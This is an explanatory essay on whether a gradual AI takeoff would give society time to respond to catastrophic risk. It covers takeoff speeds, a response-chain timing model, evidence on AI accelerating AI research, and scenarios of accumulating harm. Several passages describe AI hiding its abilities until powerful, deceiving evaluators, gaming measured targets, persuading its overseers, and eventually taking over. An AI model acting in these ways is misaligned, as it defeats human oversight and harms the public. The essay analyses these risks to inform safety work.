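# Can humanity respond to catastrophic AI risks if AI changes gradually?

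## What do gradual change and a timely response mean?

People who worry that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe have argued for almost two decades about whether it would transform the world suddenly or gradually. Catastrophe here means harm on the scale of a civilisation, including humanity permanently losing control of its own future. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Many people think a slow takeoff would be much safer than a fast one, because they expect society to notice and fix the first harms before the worst ones come. They may well be right, but that depends on what changes slowly and how long society needs to respond.

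In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated how quickly AI would advance. Hanson expected something like the Industrial Revolution, in which one invention led to the next over decades, with no single moment when everything changed. Yudkowsky expected AI to surpass human ability within a few hours to a few years. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, later took up the gradualist side, as Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts. He expects gradual progress mainly because whoever can build a powerful machine this year could probably have built a slightly weaker one last year.

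Here, AI change is gradual when capability and effects grow in steps small enough that no single step comes as a shock. The steps can still follow each other very quickly. Introducing a model of takeoff by the researcher Tom Davidson, Astral Codex Ten compares AI progress to the face of Mount Everest, where every point is only slightly higher or lower than the point a millimetre away, but skiing down is still dangerous. Davidson predicts that AI will go from doing 20% of human jobs, by economic value, to doing all of them in about three years, and that significantly superhuman AI will follow within another year. Each step might be small, but the overall change would seem fast to almost anyone living through it.

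### Three speeds

People who argue about the pace of AI tend to conflate the speeds of capability, diffusion and effects. Capability is what the best AI systems can do. Diffusion is the spread of a capability into use by firms, governments and households. Effects are the resulting changes in output, jobs, politics or safety, including harm.

An AI's capability can rise steadily while its effects jump. Yudkowsky's side of the debate relies heavily on this point, and Astral Codex Ten illustrates it with an imaginary AI whose IQ triples every year. When its IQ goes from 5 to 15, somebody publishes a paper in a minor journal, but when it goes from 66 to 200, all of society changes. The right measure would show the same rate of progress in both years, but nobody has that measure at the time.

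Regulators, customers and budgets set the pace of diffusion. Yudkowsky has suggested, apparently seriously, that AI might destroy the world before the average person can buy a self-driving car, because the car needs government approval. Revenue is a rough measure of the current pace. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd puts revenue growth for the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, at 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and an annualised 8 times in 2026. That is very fast for any industry, but revenue measures purchases, and a hospital or ministry can buy AI long before reorganising its work around it.

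AI's effects on the whole economy may stay small for years and then grow suddenly. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* argues this by dividing the economy into a part that AI drives and everything else. For illustration, suppose the AI part starts at 1% of output and doubles every year, while the rest grows by 3% a year. Total output grows by 4% in the first year and by just under 7% in the third, which a government might attribute to good economic policy. In the eighth year it grows by 53%, even though the AI part's growth rate hasn't changed.

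The speed that matters most directly for a response is how fast the harm grows, and the other two speeds matter only to the extent that they drive it. Harm that comes from wide use, such as job loss, can't happen until AI is widely adopted, but slow adoption by firms doesn't give people more time to respond to harm that a single system or user could cause.

### How slow is a slow takeoff?

Christiano proposed the debate's best-known measure, which counts takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Likewise, an eight-year doubling should come before the first two-year doubling. Astral Codex Ten notes that world output now doubles about every 25 years, which means growth of a little under 3% a year. Doubling in eight years takes growth of 9% a year, doubling in four takes 19%, and doubling in one takes 100%.

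So a "slow" takeoff includes four years in which the world economy grows more than six times as fast as it does today. In many countries, that is about one electoral term. Suppose a parliament needs three years to hold an inquiry, pass a law and set up a body to enforce it. At today's rate, the world economy grows by about 9% in that time. During a four-year doubling it grows by 68%, and during a run of one-year doublings it becomes eight times as large. The members would then be voting on evidence from a much smaller economy. Under Christiano's measure, the first one-year doubling could begin as soon as the four-year doubling ends.

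The word "slow" has caused much confusion. AI Impacts, a research group, compares Christiano's measure with the scale in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, on which a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. A takeoff could be slow by Christiano's measure but moderate on Bostrom's scale. Two people who say they expect a slow takeoff may therefore disagree by a factor of ten or more about how long there will be to act.

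Output is also an awkward measure of takeoff, because it captures AI's effects and reflects its capability only after the technology has spread through the economy. Yudkowsky describes two ways output could stay flat while capability climbs. Regulation may keep useful but imperfect AI off the market, and an AI with hostile aims may pretend to be weaker than it is until it no longer needs to. Some participants in the debate would rather measure the time between the first AI useful enough to transform the economy and the first that is far better than people at nearly everything. That seems better for research on AI itself, but output has an advantage for judging whether society can keep up, because it reflects changes that people live through.

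### The response chain

Correcting a harm takes five steps: noticing it, finding its cause, agreeing on what to do, acting, and waiting for the action to take effect. For example, electricity companies might have AI maintain their control software while the engineers who could do the work without AI gradually retire. Power cuts might grow a little longer each year.

1. Someone has to notice, which means telling a trend apart from a few bad winters.
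2. Investigators have to find the cause. Storms and old equipment are both plausible culprits, and the missing engineers don't appear in any accident report.
3. Regulators, power companies, AI suppliers and voters have to agree that the problem is worth the cost of a remedy.
4. A government has to act, perhaps with a law that requires a minimum staff of trained engineers.
5. The law has to take effect, and training an engineer takes years.

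The steps mostly happen one after another, so their times add up, and a society that is quick at four of them can still fail because of the fifth. A society's response capacity is how quickly and how well it can complete all five steps. Quality matters because if a law targets the wrong cause, the society has to return to step two with less time left.

Noticing a change is the first step in responding to it, and even that can take a while when skilled people are looking hard. Anthropic, a leading AI company, has an early warning threshold for the risks that arise when AI automates AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), by an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, concluded that the models Anthropic had on July 15 had plausibly already crossed that threshold. METR published this on November 5, nearly four months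 later. It agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low, so the delay probably did no damage. But this was about as easy as noticing gets, because Anthropic was checking its own models against a threshold it had written down in advance.

### The timing condition

A response succeeds if all its steps together take less time than the harm takes to reach its point of no return, after which nobody can correct it even if everyone sees it. Both periods start when the harm first appears. If the harm doubles every *d* years and becomes irreversible at *R* times its first size, it reaches this point after *d* × log₂ *R* years.

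Suppose the response chain takes 7 years and a harm becomes irreversible at 10 times its initial size. Since log₂ 10 is about 3.3, a harm that doubles every year reaches that point in 3.3 years, and the response comes 3.7 years too late. A harm that doubles every four years takes 13.3 years, so the response arrives with 6.3 years to spare. This is the usual argument that slower change helps, and it is a good one. But if the slower harm is also harder to see, and people notice it 7 years later than they otherwise would, the chain takes 14 years and the response comes about 0.7 years too late.

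| Harm doubles every | Chain takes | Point of no return comes after | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 7 years | 3.3 years | fails |
| 4 years | 7 years | 13.3 years | succeeds |
| 4 years, with late noticing | 14 years | 13.3 years | fails |

The numbers are illustrative, and real harms don't double at regular intervals. The extra 7 years comes from a fairly natural assumption that people notice a harm when it reaches five times its first size. Suppose the other four steps take 4.7 years. If the harm doubles every year, noticing it takes 2.3 years and all five steps take 7. If it doubles every four years, noticing it takes 9.3 years and all five steps take 14.

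On that assumption, people can still respond in time if the harm grows slowly enough. With a doubling time of five years, the chain takes 16.3 years and the point of no return comes after 16.6, and the margin grows as the doubling time lengthens. The outlook is much worse if people react to how fast a harm is rising and pay little attention to how large it already is. A harm of size 5 that doubles yearly adds another 5 over the next year. Suppose nobody takes alarm at a yearly rise of less than 5. A harm that doubles every four years would then have to reach about 26 times its first size before anyone took alarm, but it would have become irreversible at 10. A slower harm would have to grow even larger before anyone reacted. The outcome therefore depends heavily on what people notice, which is an empirical question that arithmetic can't settle.

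AI companies are aware of the timing problem. In its safety report on an earlier model, Gemini 3 Pro, Google included among its threat models that AI progress could speed up enough to make it hard for human oversight and governance to respond in time.

A contributor to an online forum made a similar argument about safety research. If takeoff lasts *N* years and the research needed to make AI safe takes *N* + 1, the result is bad even if *N* is large. Hiring more people may not close the gap, because some research has to happen in sequence. Every group with a supercomputer then has to understand and apply the results, and some correct ideas, such as plate tectonics, took decades to be widely accepted. Someone replied that bias in machine learning had become close to a consensus concern in about five years. The first contributor answered that the goal is something like bridge-building, where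 engineers have settled practices and the law requires them, and that work on bias was not nearly that far along. This seems right, since most of the work of responding to a problem remains after people agree that it exists.

A slower takeoff can still help under the *N* + 1 argument. If the research takes some fixed but unknown time, a longer takeoff is more likely to leave enough time for it, and researchers may learn more from the AI systems they can study along the way. But the argument means that nobody can infer safety from the length of takeoff alone, and it is a reason to begin the research early, however slow one expects takeoff to be.

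### How fast AI is moving now

In late 2026, two leading companies look rather different on this question. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) gives the uncertainty range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the study took 11 weeks and drew on internal performance data, staff surveys and about 15 interviews. METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further.

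It is less clear how general the speed-up is. Lorica reports that the estimate falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models, and that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Outsiders can't check the strongest part of the case, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why doubling the pace of AI progress probably takes a much larger speed-up in researchers' labour. Capability grows through more computing power and better algorithms. If computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter about equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that figure, or four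 to nine times, and by more as the easy ideas run out. Cotra's very uncertain estimate is a tenfold speed-up, close to the twelvefold one that Anthropic's staff report informally. If the acceleration compounds, Cotra's naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, within a year.

Google DeepMind gave a much calmer account in October. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on a new model, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, but said that some components are becoming automated while humans remain involved. By the end of November, the company's tone had changed. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads the lab, had called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities. Recursive self-improvement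 is the use of AI models to build better AI models, which then build better ones. The two statements are compatible if "major factor" means a lot of help and "end-to-end" means the whole process from idea to finished model.

There is also direct evidence that AI could not yet do the whole job alone. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether AI agents could independently discover a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. This is compatible with METR's result, because an assistant can greatly speed up a researcher it could not replace.

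It is hard to forecast takeoff confidently from any of this. The pace at Anthropic could double again, or an unforeseen bottleneck could slow it. Even Christiano, who argued that takeoff would probably be gradual, gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. It is therefore best to treat gradual change as an assumption and work out what follows from it. People will have less time than even the "slow" scenarios allow if change is not gradual, but with gradual change they still have to finish the response chain before the harm becomes irreversible.

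## Why might slower change be safer?

A harm that grows slowly leaves more years to respond, which is itself a reason to prefer gradual change. Most optimists also believe that people will respond better if they have those years. They expect engineers to learn from small failures, the public to see the danger building, defenders to improve along with attackers, and no single AI project to get so far ahead that others can't restrain it. Any one of these arguments could fail while the others hold.

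### What people could do with more time

If AI improves in small steps, the first system with a serious fault will usually be only a little more powerful than systems people already handle safely. The fault should then do limited damage, and engineers can fix it before they build anything stronger. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives a medical example. The company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and found it accurate in internal tests. But in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. The failure was serious but local, and people could find its cause. The tool relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had been using the doctors' own suspicions to predict sepsis.

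Regulators can learn in the same way. In the Flash Crash of 2010, US share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour. Automated trading probably contributed. Regulators then added curbs such as circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too far.

Small steps reduce risk mainly by letting people learn from each one. Suppose it takes ten steps to reach some level of AI, and each carries a 2% chance of catastrophe. Without learning, the total chance is about 18%, so a single leap with an 18% chance would be no worse. If people learn enough from each step to halve the risk of the next, the total falls to about 4%. But they can only learn if they stop to look at what went wrong.

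Slower change helps engineers learn from early failures only if later failures resemble them. An AI that behaved well while it was weak so that it could gain power later would give engineers no smaller failure to study first. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem. Evaluators already test leading models for it, and they can examine a model's internals as well as its behaviour. Better AI makes deception easier, but it also helps evaluators catch it. These are reasonable points, but they don't establish that detection will keep up with deception.

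Small failures are useful to people other than engineers because they are evidence that a danger is real. A minister who would not act on a theoretical argument might act after five years of worsening incidents. Gradual progress also lets researchers plot a trend. If this year's models complete some dangerous task one time in fifty, and next year's one time in ten, a government can plan for the year after that. People may or may not heed such warning shots, meaning alarming events that fall short of catastrophe.

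Defenders can use the same technology as attackers. Software testers have long used tools called fuzzers, which feed a program unusual inputs until something breaks and find flaws on a scale no human could match. Anyone could download fuzzers, including criminals, but Kapoor and Narayanan point out in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) that they became core tools of defence, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists nine such advantages for defenders, including that they choose how to lay out their networks and can watch what happens on them. Attackers have advantages too, since they choose when and whom to attack and need to succeed only once.

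Even if defenders eventually catch up, attackers can do serious harm first. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that in the early years of the internet, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites. Defenders may also have little time to respond. Schneier (2026), in *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability*, quotes a warning from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, that "cyber risk assumptions can become outdated in months, not years".

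Slower change makes it less likely that one project will gain a decisive lead. Suppose a project is six months ahead of its nearest rival. If AI doubles in ability every year, on some suitable measure, the leader's AI is about 1.4 times as capable as the rival's. If it doubles every month, the leader's is 64 times as capable. Rivals and governments could probably restrain the project in the slow case, but perhaps nobody could in the fast one. The leading projects are currently fairly close, and Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that the best AI is at most a few months ahead of what the public can get. This makes it harder for one company to dominate, but it also means that a dangerous capability reaches the public within months and that more projects could make a fatal mistake.

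### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor make the best-known argument that institutions will have plenty of time. They call AI a "normal technology", a category in which they include technologies as consequential as electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, because a new method has to pass through several stages before it changes much, and each stage has its own speed limits.

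| Stage | What happens | What slows it |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers develop new methods, such as large language models | Computing costs, and a habit of crowding around the same ideas |
| Innovation | Companies turn the methods into products | Unreliability, knowledge nobody has written down, the cost of experimenting on real people |
| Diffusion | People and organisations adopt the products and reorganise around them | Habits, training, law, the structure of firms |

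Fast progress at one stage doesn't necessarily lead to fast progress at the next. The program AlphaZero learned to play chess better than any human by playing against itself for a few hours. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop, since better cars can drive in more realistic conditions and collect better data. But this process took over two decades because mistakes on a real road can kill people.

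Electricity was slow at the last stage, when factories had to adapt to it. Nearly 40 years after Edison opened the first central power station, its benefits still hardly showed in the productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little from just switching to electric power. To benefit, they had to redesign whole factories around the production line, then hire and train people differently.

Narayanan and Kapoor see the same pattern in AI. By August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Their *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) adds that almost a year after ChatGPT gained its more powerful "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of users chose one on any given day. These figures are old for AI, and the leading companies' revenue has since grown several times over. Still, even Derek Thompson, a critic of Narayanan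 and Kapoor, accepts that the broader economy looked fairly ordinary in the spring of 2026.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it, so regulators, insurers, courts and customers have many chances to intervene. They also expect organisations to test a system on minor tasks before trusting it with major ones. For example, if a robot told to get paperclips as quickly as possible steals them, its owners will shut it down long before anyone puts it in charge of a factory.

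This argument is persuasive about banks and hospitals, but less so about AI companies, which can use a new model in their own research almost immediately. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that this is already speeding up progress. Narayanan and Kapoor think their argument would hold even if AI learned to improve itself, because the main obstacles to power are outside the AI. But they acknowledge in a footnote to the guide that they are more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happens. They also leave military AI out of their analysis, which is a big omission for anyone worried about catastrophe.

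### Attackers don't have to wait

Many readers have accepted Kapoor and Narayanan's argument about jobs but not their argument about safety. In their 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan explain that the jobs argument depends on slow diffusion, while their argument about misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a given capability, since an attacker can do harm without waiting for organisations to adopt it.

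An accountancy firm that wants to replace its staff with AI has to satisfy clients and regulators and rebuild its procedures, while a criminal using AI to extort money from that firm needs only one attack that works. Nguyen's *Scaling Intelligence* describes a campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which Chinese state-sponsored hackers used its Claude model to do 80 to 90% of the work of spying on roughly thirty targets.

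Saxe points out in *Exploits don't cause cyberattacks* that attackers, like other people, face cultural and organisational barriers, and thinks their use of AI is rising slowly for now. Attackers who want biological weapons also face physical barriers. They still have to get materials, use specialised equipment and master skills that are hard to learn from text.

But slow diffusion may make misuse worse, because defenders are often organisations that adopt technology slowly. Kapoor and Narayanan name schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies among the poorly defended. If a hospital takes three years to approve and install an AI security system, while a criminal gang takes three weeks to start using a new model, the slow adoption that protects the hospital's staff from losing their jobs also leaves its patients exposed. Kapoor and Narayanan propose heavy investment in resilience,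 so they are not relying on slow diffusion alone to keep people safe.

### Do people sleepwalk into disasters?

All of this assumes that people will use the time they get. The philosopher Stefan Schubert thinks forecasters tend to be too gloomy about this. In *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* (2016), he describes a tendency to predict disaster by assuming that people will do nothing to prevent it.

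He suggests two causes. Extending a trend is easier than working out how people will act to break it, and people confuse forecasts with warnings. A warning describes what will happen if nobody acts, while a forecast should account for the action people will probably take. The confusion may be useful, because a confident prediction of disaster can frighten people into preventing it.

Schubert's examples include Marx's prediction that the ruling classes would fail to prevent a revolution, forecasts that the world would run out of resources, and the Y2K bug. Many computer systems stored years as two digits and could have mistaken 2000 for 1900, but programmers fixed the important ones in time.

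*Always Account for Adaptation* (2026) applies similar reasoning to AI. Most organisations have terrible computer security, but they may have neglected it because attacks were rare enough that better security wasn't worth the trouble. If so, they could improve a lot, fairly cheaply, once attacks became common. Likewise, people who know that anyone can fake a video will stop trusting videos from strangers.

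Commenters who replied to Schubert gave their own examples, of which the First World War is probably the most troubling. Diplomats had more than a month between the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand on 28 June 1914 and the start of general war in early August. The crisis was widely known, and resolving it required no scientific breakthrough. But the governments were rivals that valued other aims besides peace, and each feared what the others would do if it held back. In terms of the response chain, they noticed the danger but did not reach agreement.

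The *Titanic* took over two and a half hours to sink, which was long enough to fill the lifeboats, but the crew sent some away partly empty and the owners hadn't provided enough. One commenter says that traders felt free to be reckless before the 2008 financial crisis because they thought the authorities had learned to prevent recessions. If so, confidence that somebody would respond helped cause the crisis. Schubert acknowledges this danger and says that optimistic predictions may defeat themselves just as pessimistic ones do.

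Examples alone can't settle the matter. To measure sleepwalk bias, researchers would need a representative sample of predicted disasters, including forgotten ones, and would have to judge which ones people averted and which would not have happened anyway. Schubert thinks only that people overestimate how often others sleepwalk into disaster. Some of his readers missed that this could still happen fairly often.

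His most useful contribution may be the list he added after reading the comments. He expects people to sleepwalk when:

1. the catastrophe comes too fast for them to react;
2. they can't easily observe it, or can't tell whether it will happen;
3. it isn't vivid enough to override more immediate concerns;
4. conflict or free-riding gets in the way;
5. the problem is technically harder than they first thought.

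The only clear benefit of gradual change is more time to respond. That might help people resolve a conflict or solve a technical problem, but slower change could also make the danger less vivid. Several of these conditions look unfavorable for AI. Schubert himself gives human-level AI as a possible example of a catastrophe that is hard to observe in advance, and companies and countries are competing fiercely to build it. Y2K was much easier to handle because it had a fixed date and a known cause, and each firm had good reason to fix its own systems. It is therefore reassuring only if there is reason to think AI will resemble Y2K more than July 1914.

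### Does only the end point matter?

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, think the pace of change mostly doesn't matter. In *What if AI is developed only slowly*, part of the book's online supplement, they say their predictions concern "endpoints, not pathways". AI might become truly dangerous in six months, or the field might stall for six years and then need another six for an idea to mature. Either way, they argue, AI keeps improving, humans can't improve themselves indefinitely to keep up, and AIs gain more and more power. Once some group of AIs could take the planet's resources for itself, humanity has passed the point of no return, and the future goes badly unless something in that group cares deeply about people.

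Narayanan and Kapoor would deny that human abilities stay fixed while AI improves. They think human power comes mainly from tools, so AI should be compared with people who use AI. In their original essay, they even deny that AI could be more intelligent, in any useful sense, than people working with it. But they acknowledge that in chess a human partner can hardly do better than defer to the machine. They expect few important tasks to be like chess. If many turn out to be, AI will increasingly do the work while people watch.

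One reply to the objection doesn't depend on this optimism about human ability. By Yudkowsky and Soares's own account, the outcome depends on what the AIs care about and whether they get into a position to take over. People could influence both before then by learning to give AI better goals, refusing to hand over certain powers, or agreeing to stop. It's hard to see how having thirty years rather than three could make no difference to the chance of finding a solution, though if people waste the time, slow change leads to the same outcome as fast change. The objection does show that slowness isn't enough by itself.

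### Persuasion and forecasting in 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor made two predictions that bear on whether humans can keep up with AI. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events, particularly humans working in teams with simple tools. They made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest. Critics say both predictions have already failed or soon will.

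In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In one of them, AI systems competed with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, to change people's minds about British policy. The debaters chose the issues, prepared in advance and could win cash bonuses. They moved opinion by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat about something unrelated, and the AI moved it 4.6 points more than they did. The researchers then let debaters study and practise against the AI that had beaten them, which narrowed the gap but did not close it.

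The researchers also tested behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation with either an AI or a professional fundraiser. The fundraisers increased donations by an average of 6.6 pence per person, and the AI by 21.3 pence.

Strictly speaking, this doesn't refute the prediction. Changing one's mind about a policy requires no sacrifice, and giving away a few pence isn't seriously against one's interests. In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor had already dismissed an earlier experiment on the same grounds, even though its participants could give up £20. The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months after the opinion experiments, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the debaters and other human persuaders had no detectable effect left.

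But the results weaken the reasoning behind the prediction. Narayanan and Kapoor thought that humans were already close to the limit of persuasiveness, and that machine speed didn't matter in most areas. In these experiments, speed seems to have been decisive. The AI wrote messages of about 294 words almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. They didn't test debaters with AI help during the conversation, which would have been a fairer test of people with tools.

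People may become more sceptical of clever arguments with experience, but there isn't much sign of it yet. Participants in the study could hardly tell true claims from false ones, and the false claims were about as persuasive. Earlier research had found that labelling a message as AI-written didn't make it less persuasive. This matters for controlling AI as well as for politics, because an AI with bad aims might be able to persuade the people whose job is to check it.

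The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) reports that several AI systems are now statistically indistinguishable in accuracy from superforecasters, people with unusually accurate forecasting records. One system ranks above the typical superforecaster on questions from prediction markets. The institute acknowledges that it last collected human forecasts in 2024 and that the results fit parity better than an AI lead.

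Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) objects that those humans worked largely alone, although research shows that teams do better. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has a financial interest in the answer, but the objection is good because the original prediction was specifically about teams. The paper also argues that AI systems may just be copying market prices. An earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown.

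A tournament at the start of 2026 tested something closer to the prediction. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* reports that the forecasting website's professional forecasters still beat the bots. A team of ten professionals answered 99 of the 297 questions. Good Judgment quotes Metaculus as saying that its professionals have led "by a large margin" in all of its quarterly competitions. Well-known models used without special software do worse, and were still far from the professionals in May, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. So the forecasting prediction still held as of the spring, but resting a safety plan on it would be unwise, because the Forecasting Research Institute's results suggest that the gap is closing.

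### What the optimistic case depends on

Gradual change is likely to make people safer if the following premises hold:

1. **Early failures are informative.** Weaker systems must fail in ways that resemble the failures of stronger ones, and must not hide them.
2. **Defenders keep pace with attackers.** It isn't enough for companies to adopt AI slowly if criminals and hostile states adopt it quickly.
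3. **Capabilities stay visible and widely shared.** *Always Account for Adaptation* concedes that people may fail to adapt if AI capabilities are secret, concentrated and sudden, and these tend to go together.
4. **Rivals can agree on a remedy.** The governments of 1914 had time and information, and still went to war.
5. **People use the time to change where AI is heading.** They have to make AI trustworthy, limit its power or stop building it while they still can.

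## How could harm reach catastrophe without a sudden shock?

Optimists about gradual change mostly have in mind identifiable failures, such as a medical tool that misses sepsis or a crash in share prices. Several writers have described how AI could lead to catastrophe without such a failure, or with one that comes only when society is already too weak to recover. They disagree about what goes wrong, and so about how early people would have to step in. None of them has data on how likely their scenario is, only arguments about how it could happen. A good test of each argument is whether every step would still follow if people were trying to stop it.

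### When measures drift from goals

Christiano expects AI to progress gradually, but he still worries about it. In *What failure looks like* (2019), he argues that a catastrophe could grow out of the ordinary fact that some goals are much easier to measure than others. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try a hundred ways of persuading him and keep whichever works. Nobody can use the same method to help Bob decide whether Alice would make a good leader, because no quick result shows whether the help was any good. Machine learning, in which software improves by trial and error on data, lets people try vastly more strategies, so it improves persuasion faster than it improves advice.

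He expects things to go wrong in roughly this order:

1. Organisations set AI to work on targets that stand in for what people want. A company aims at profit, a police force at fewer complaints, a government at voters' approval.
2. The targets work well for a while, and people get richer.
3. AI finds ways to hit a target without serving its purpose. Complaints about crime fall because the police hide their failures or make complaining harder.
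4. People notice, choose better targets and ban the worst abuses.
5. Society becomes too complicated for people to make these repairs themselves, so they hand the job to AI, which again works towards something measurable.
6. People can no longer tell whether things are going well, because most of what they see comes from systems that succeed by making things look good.

Correction has to come at the fourth step, while people can still judge the results without relying on the target. Suppose a city's police report that burglaries have fallen by 30%. If insurance claims for burglary have fallen by as much, the police have probably done their job, but if claims haven't fallen at all, somebody is probably hiding burglaries. The city can tell only because insurers count burglaries for their own reasons. Once the insurers' AI has a target of discouraging claims, and the newspapers' AI has a target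 of keeping readers content, the city may have no independent count left.

Christiano expects people to push back later, but he doesn't expect it to work. Many will feel that something has gone wrong, and populist movements will demand reform without knowing what to reform. A country that slows down will fall behind its rivals economically and militarily. Well-informed people will disagree about whether there is a problem, because AI that serves narrow interests looks much like ordinary corporate lobbying. Eventually, he told the podcast AXRP (2021), nobody can reverse the changes, because almost everyone "doing anything in the world" by then, including AI systems, doesn't want to.

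The early steps are easy to believe, since people gamed targets long before AI existed. It is less clear that people would get stuck between the fourth and sixth steps. Carl Shulman, another researcher, argued in reply to the post that this halfway state would be unstable. In his view, if AI mostly did what people wanted, they would immediately use it to build more trustworthy AI and undo the manipulation, and if they had already lost the power to do that, they would go on to lose nearly all control. Christiano thinks it more likely than not that people will make AI trustworthy enough to avoid catastrophe.

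He also conceded that the slow part of his story might be quite short. He expects AI capable of causing a catastrophe to arrive only shortly before AI transforms everything, and he guessed that about a year might pass between things going seriously wrong and a takeover by force. Even if each step were gradual, the whole decline could be over before a parliament could hold an inquiry and pass a law. *What failure looks like* also has a second, more violent part, in which some AI systems learn to seek influence, behave well while that helps them gain it, and stop cooperating during a war or some other crisis that people can't recover from.

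### Small harms and a trigger

A crisis is also central to the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's scenario, but hers doesn't need AI with aims of its own. Her paper *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) distinguishes two routes to catastrophe. On the "decisive" route, one extremely powerful AI causes a disaster directly. On the "accumulative" route, many AI systems each do moderate damage to the economy, politics or security, and the damage builds up until a society that used to recover from shocks no longer can.

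Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a society can survive any shock smaller than 100 on some scale, and that a shock of 50 comes every few decades. Seven AI harms arrive one after another, and each lowers this limit by a tenth of its current value. No single harm would cause much alarm, but after all seven the limit is 48, and the next shock of 50 destroys the society. If the harms also make each other worse, it takes fewer than seven. Kasirzadeh has in mind chain reactions like those in a power network, where the failure of one station can overload the next.

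She illustrates the idea with a scenario set in 2040, called MISTER after its harms: manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In the scenario, fake videos and propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals hack internet-connected fridges and mirrors to steal people's identities, and private laboratories with little expertise use AI to make deadlier germs. Governments, including democratic ones, watch people so closely that many censor themselves. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth.

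Then attackers use AI to strike power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts crash financial markets that AI had already made unstable. Riots break out, and efforts to restore order go badly because people no longer trust the news or one another. Minor faults in the AI systems that support hospitals and communications become serious. Governments are too busy at home to coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

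People would have to break this chain before the trigger, because afterwards the institutions that should organise a response would be failing. They would have many chances, and they wouldn't have to fix everything. If grid operators could restore power by hand within a day, the attack might cause no more than a week of serious disruption. But nobody has the job of adding up the harms. A privacy regulator watches surveillance, a labour ministry watches jobs, and each might reasonably conclude that its own problem is manageable. Kasirzadeh therefore proposes a network of bodies that monitor different sectors and share data on how harms combine, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole banking system.

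The trigger is the least convincing part of the scenario. Kasirzadeh's hypothesis is that even a modest disturbance could bring down a weakened society, but the scenario's trigger is a simultaneous attack on the power grids of three continents, which would be a disaster for a healthy one. She also considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without permanently ruining humanity's prospects, and replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected, as Covid showed when an outbreak in one region disrupted economies everywhere. That is a good reason to expect shocks to spread, but a weaker reason to expect permanent damage, since most economies recovered from Covid within a few years and connections between countries also helped to spread the vaccines.

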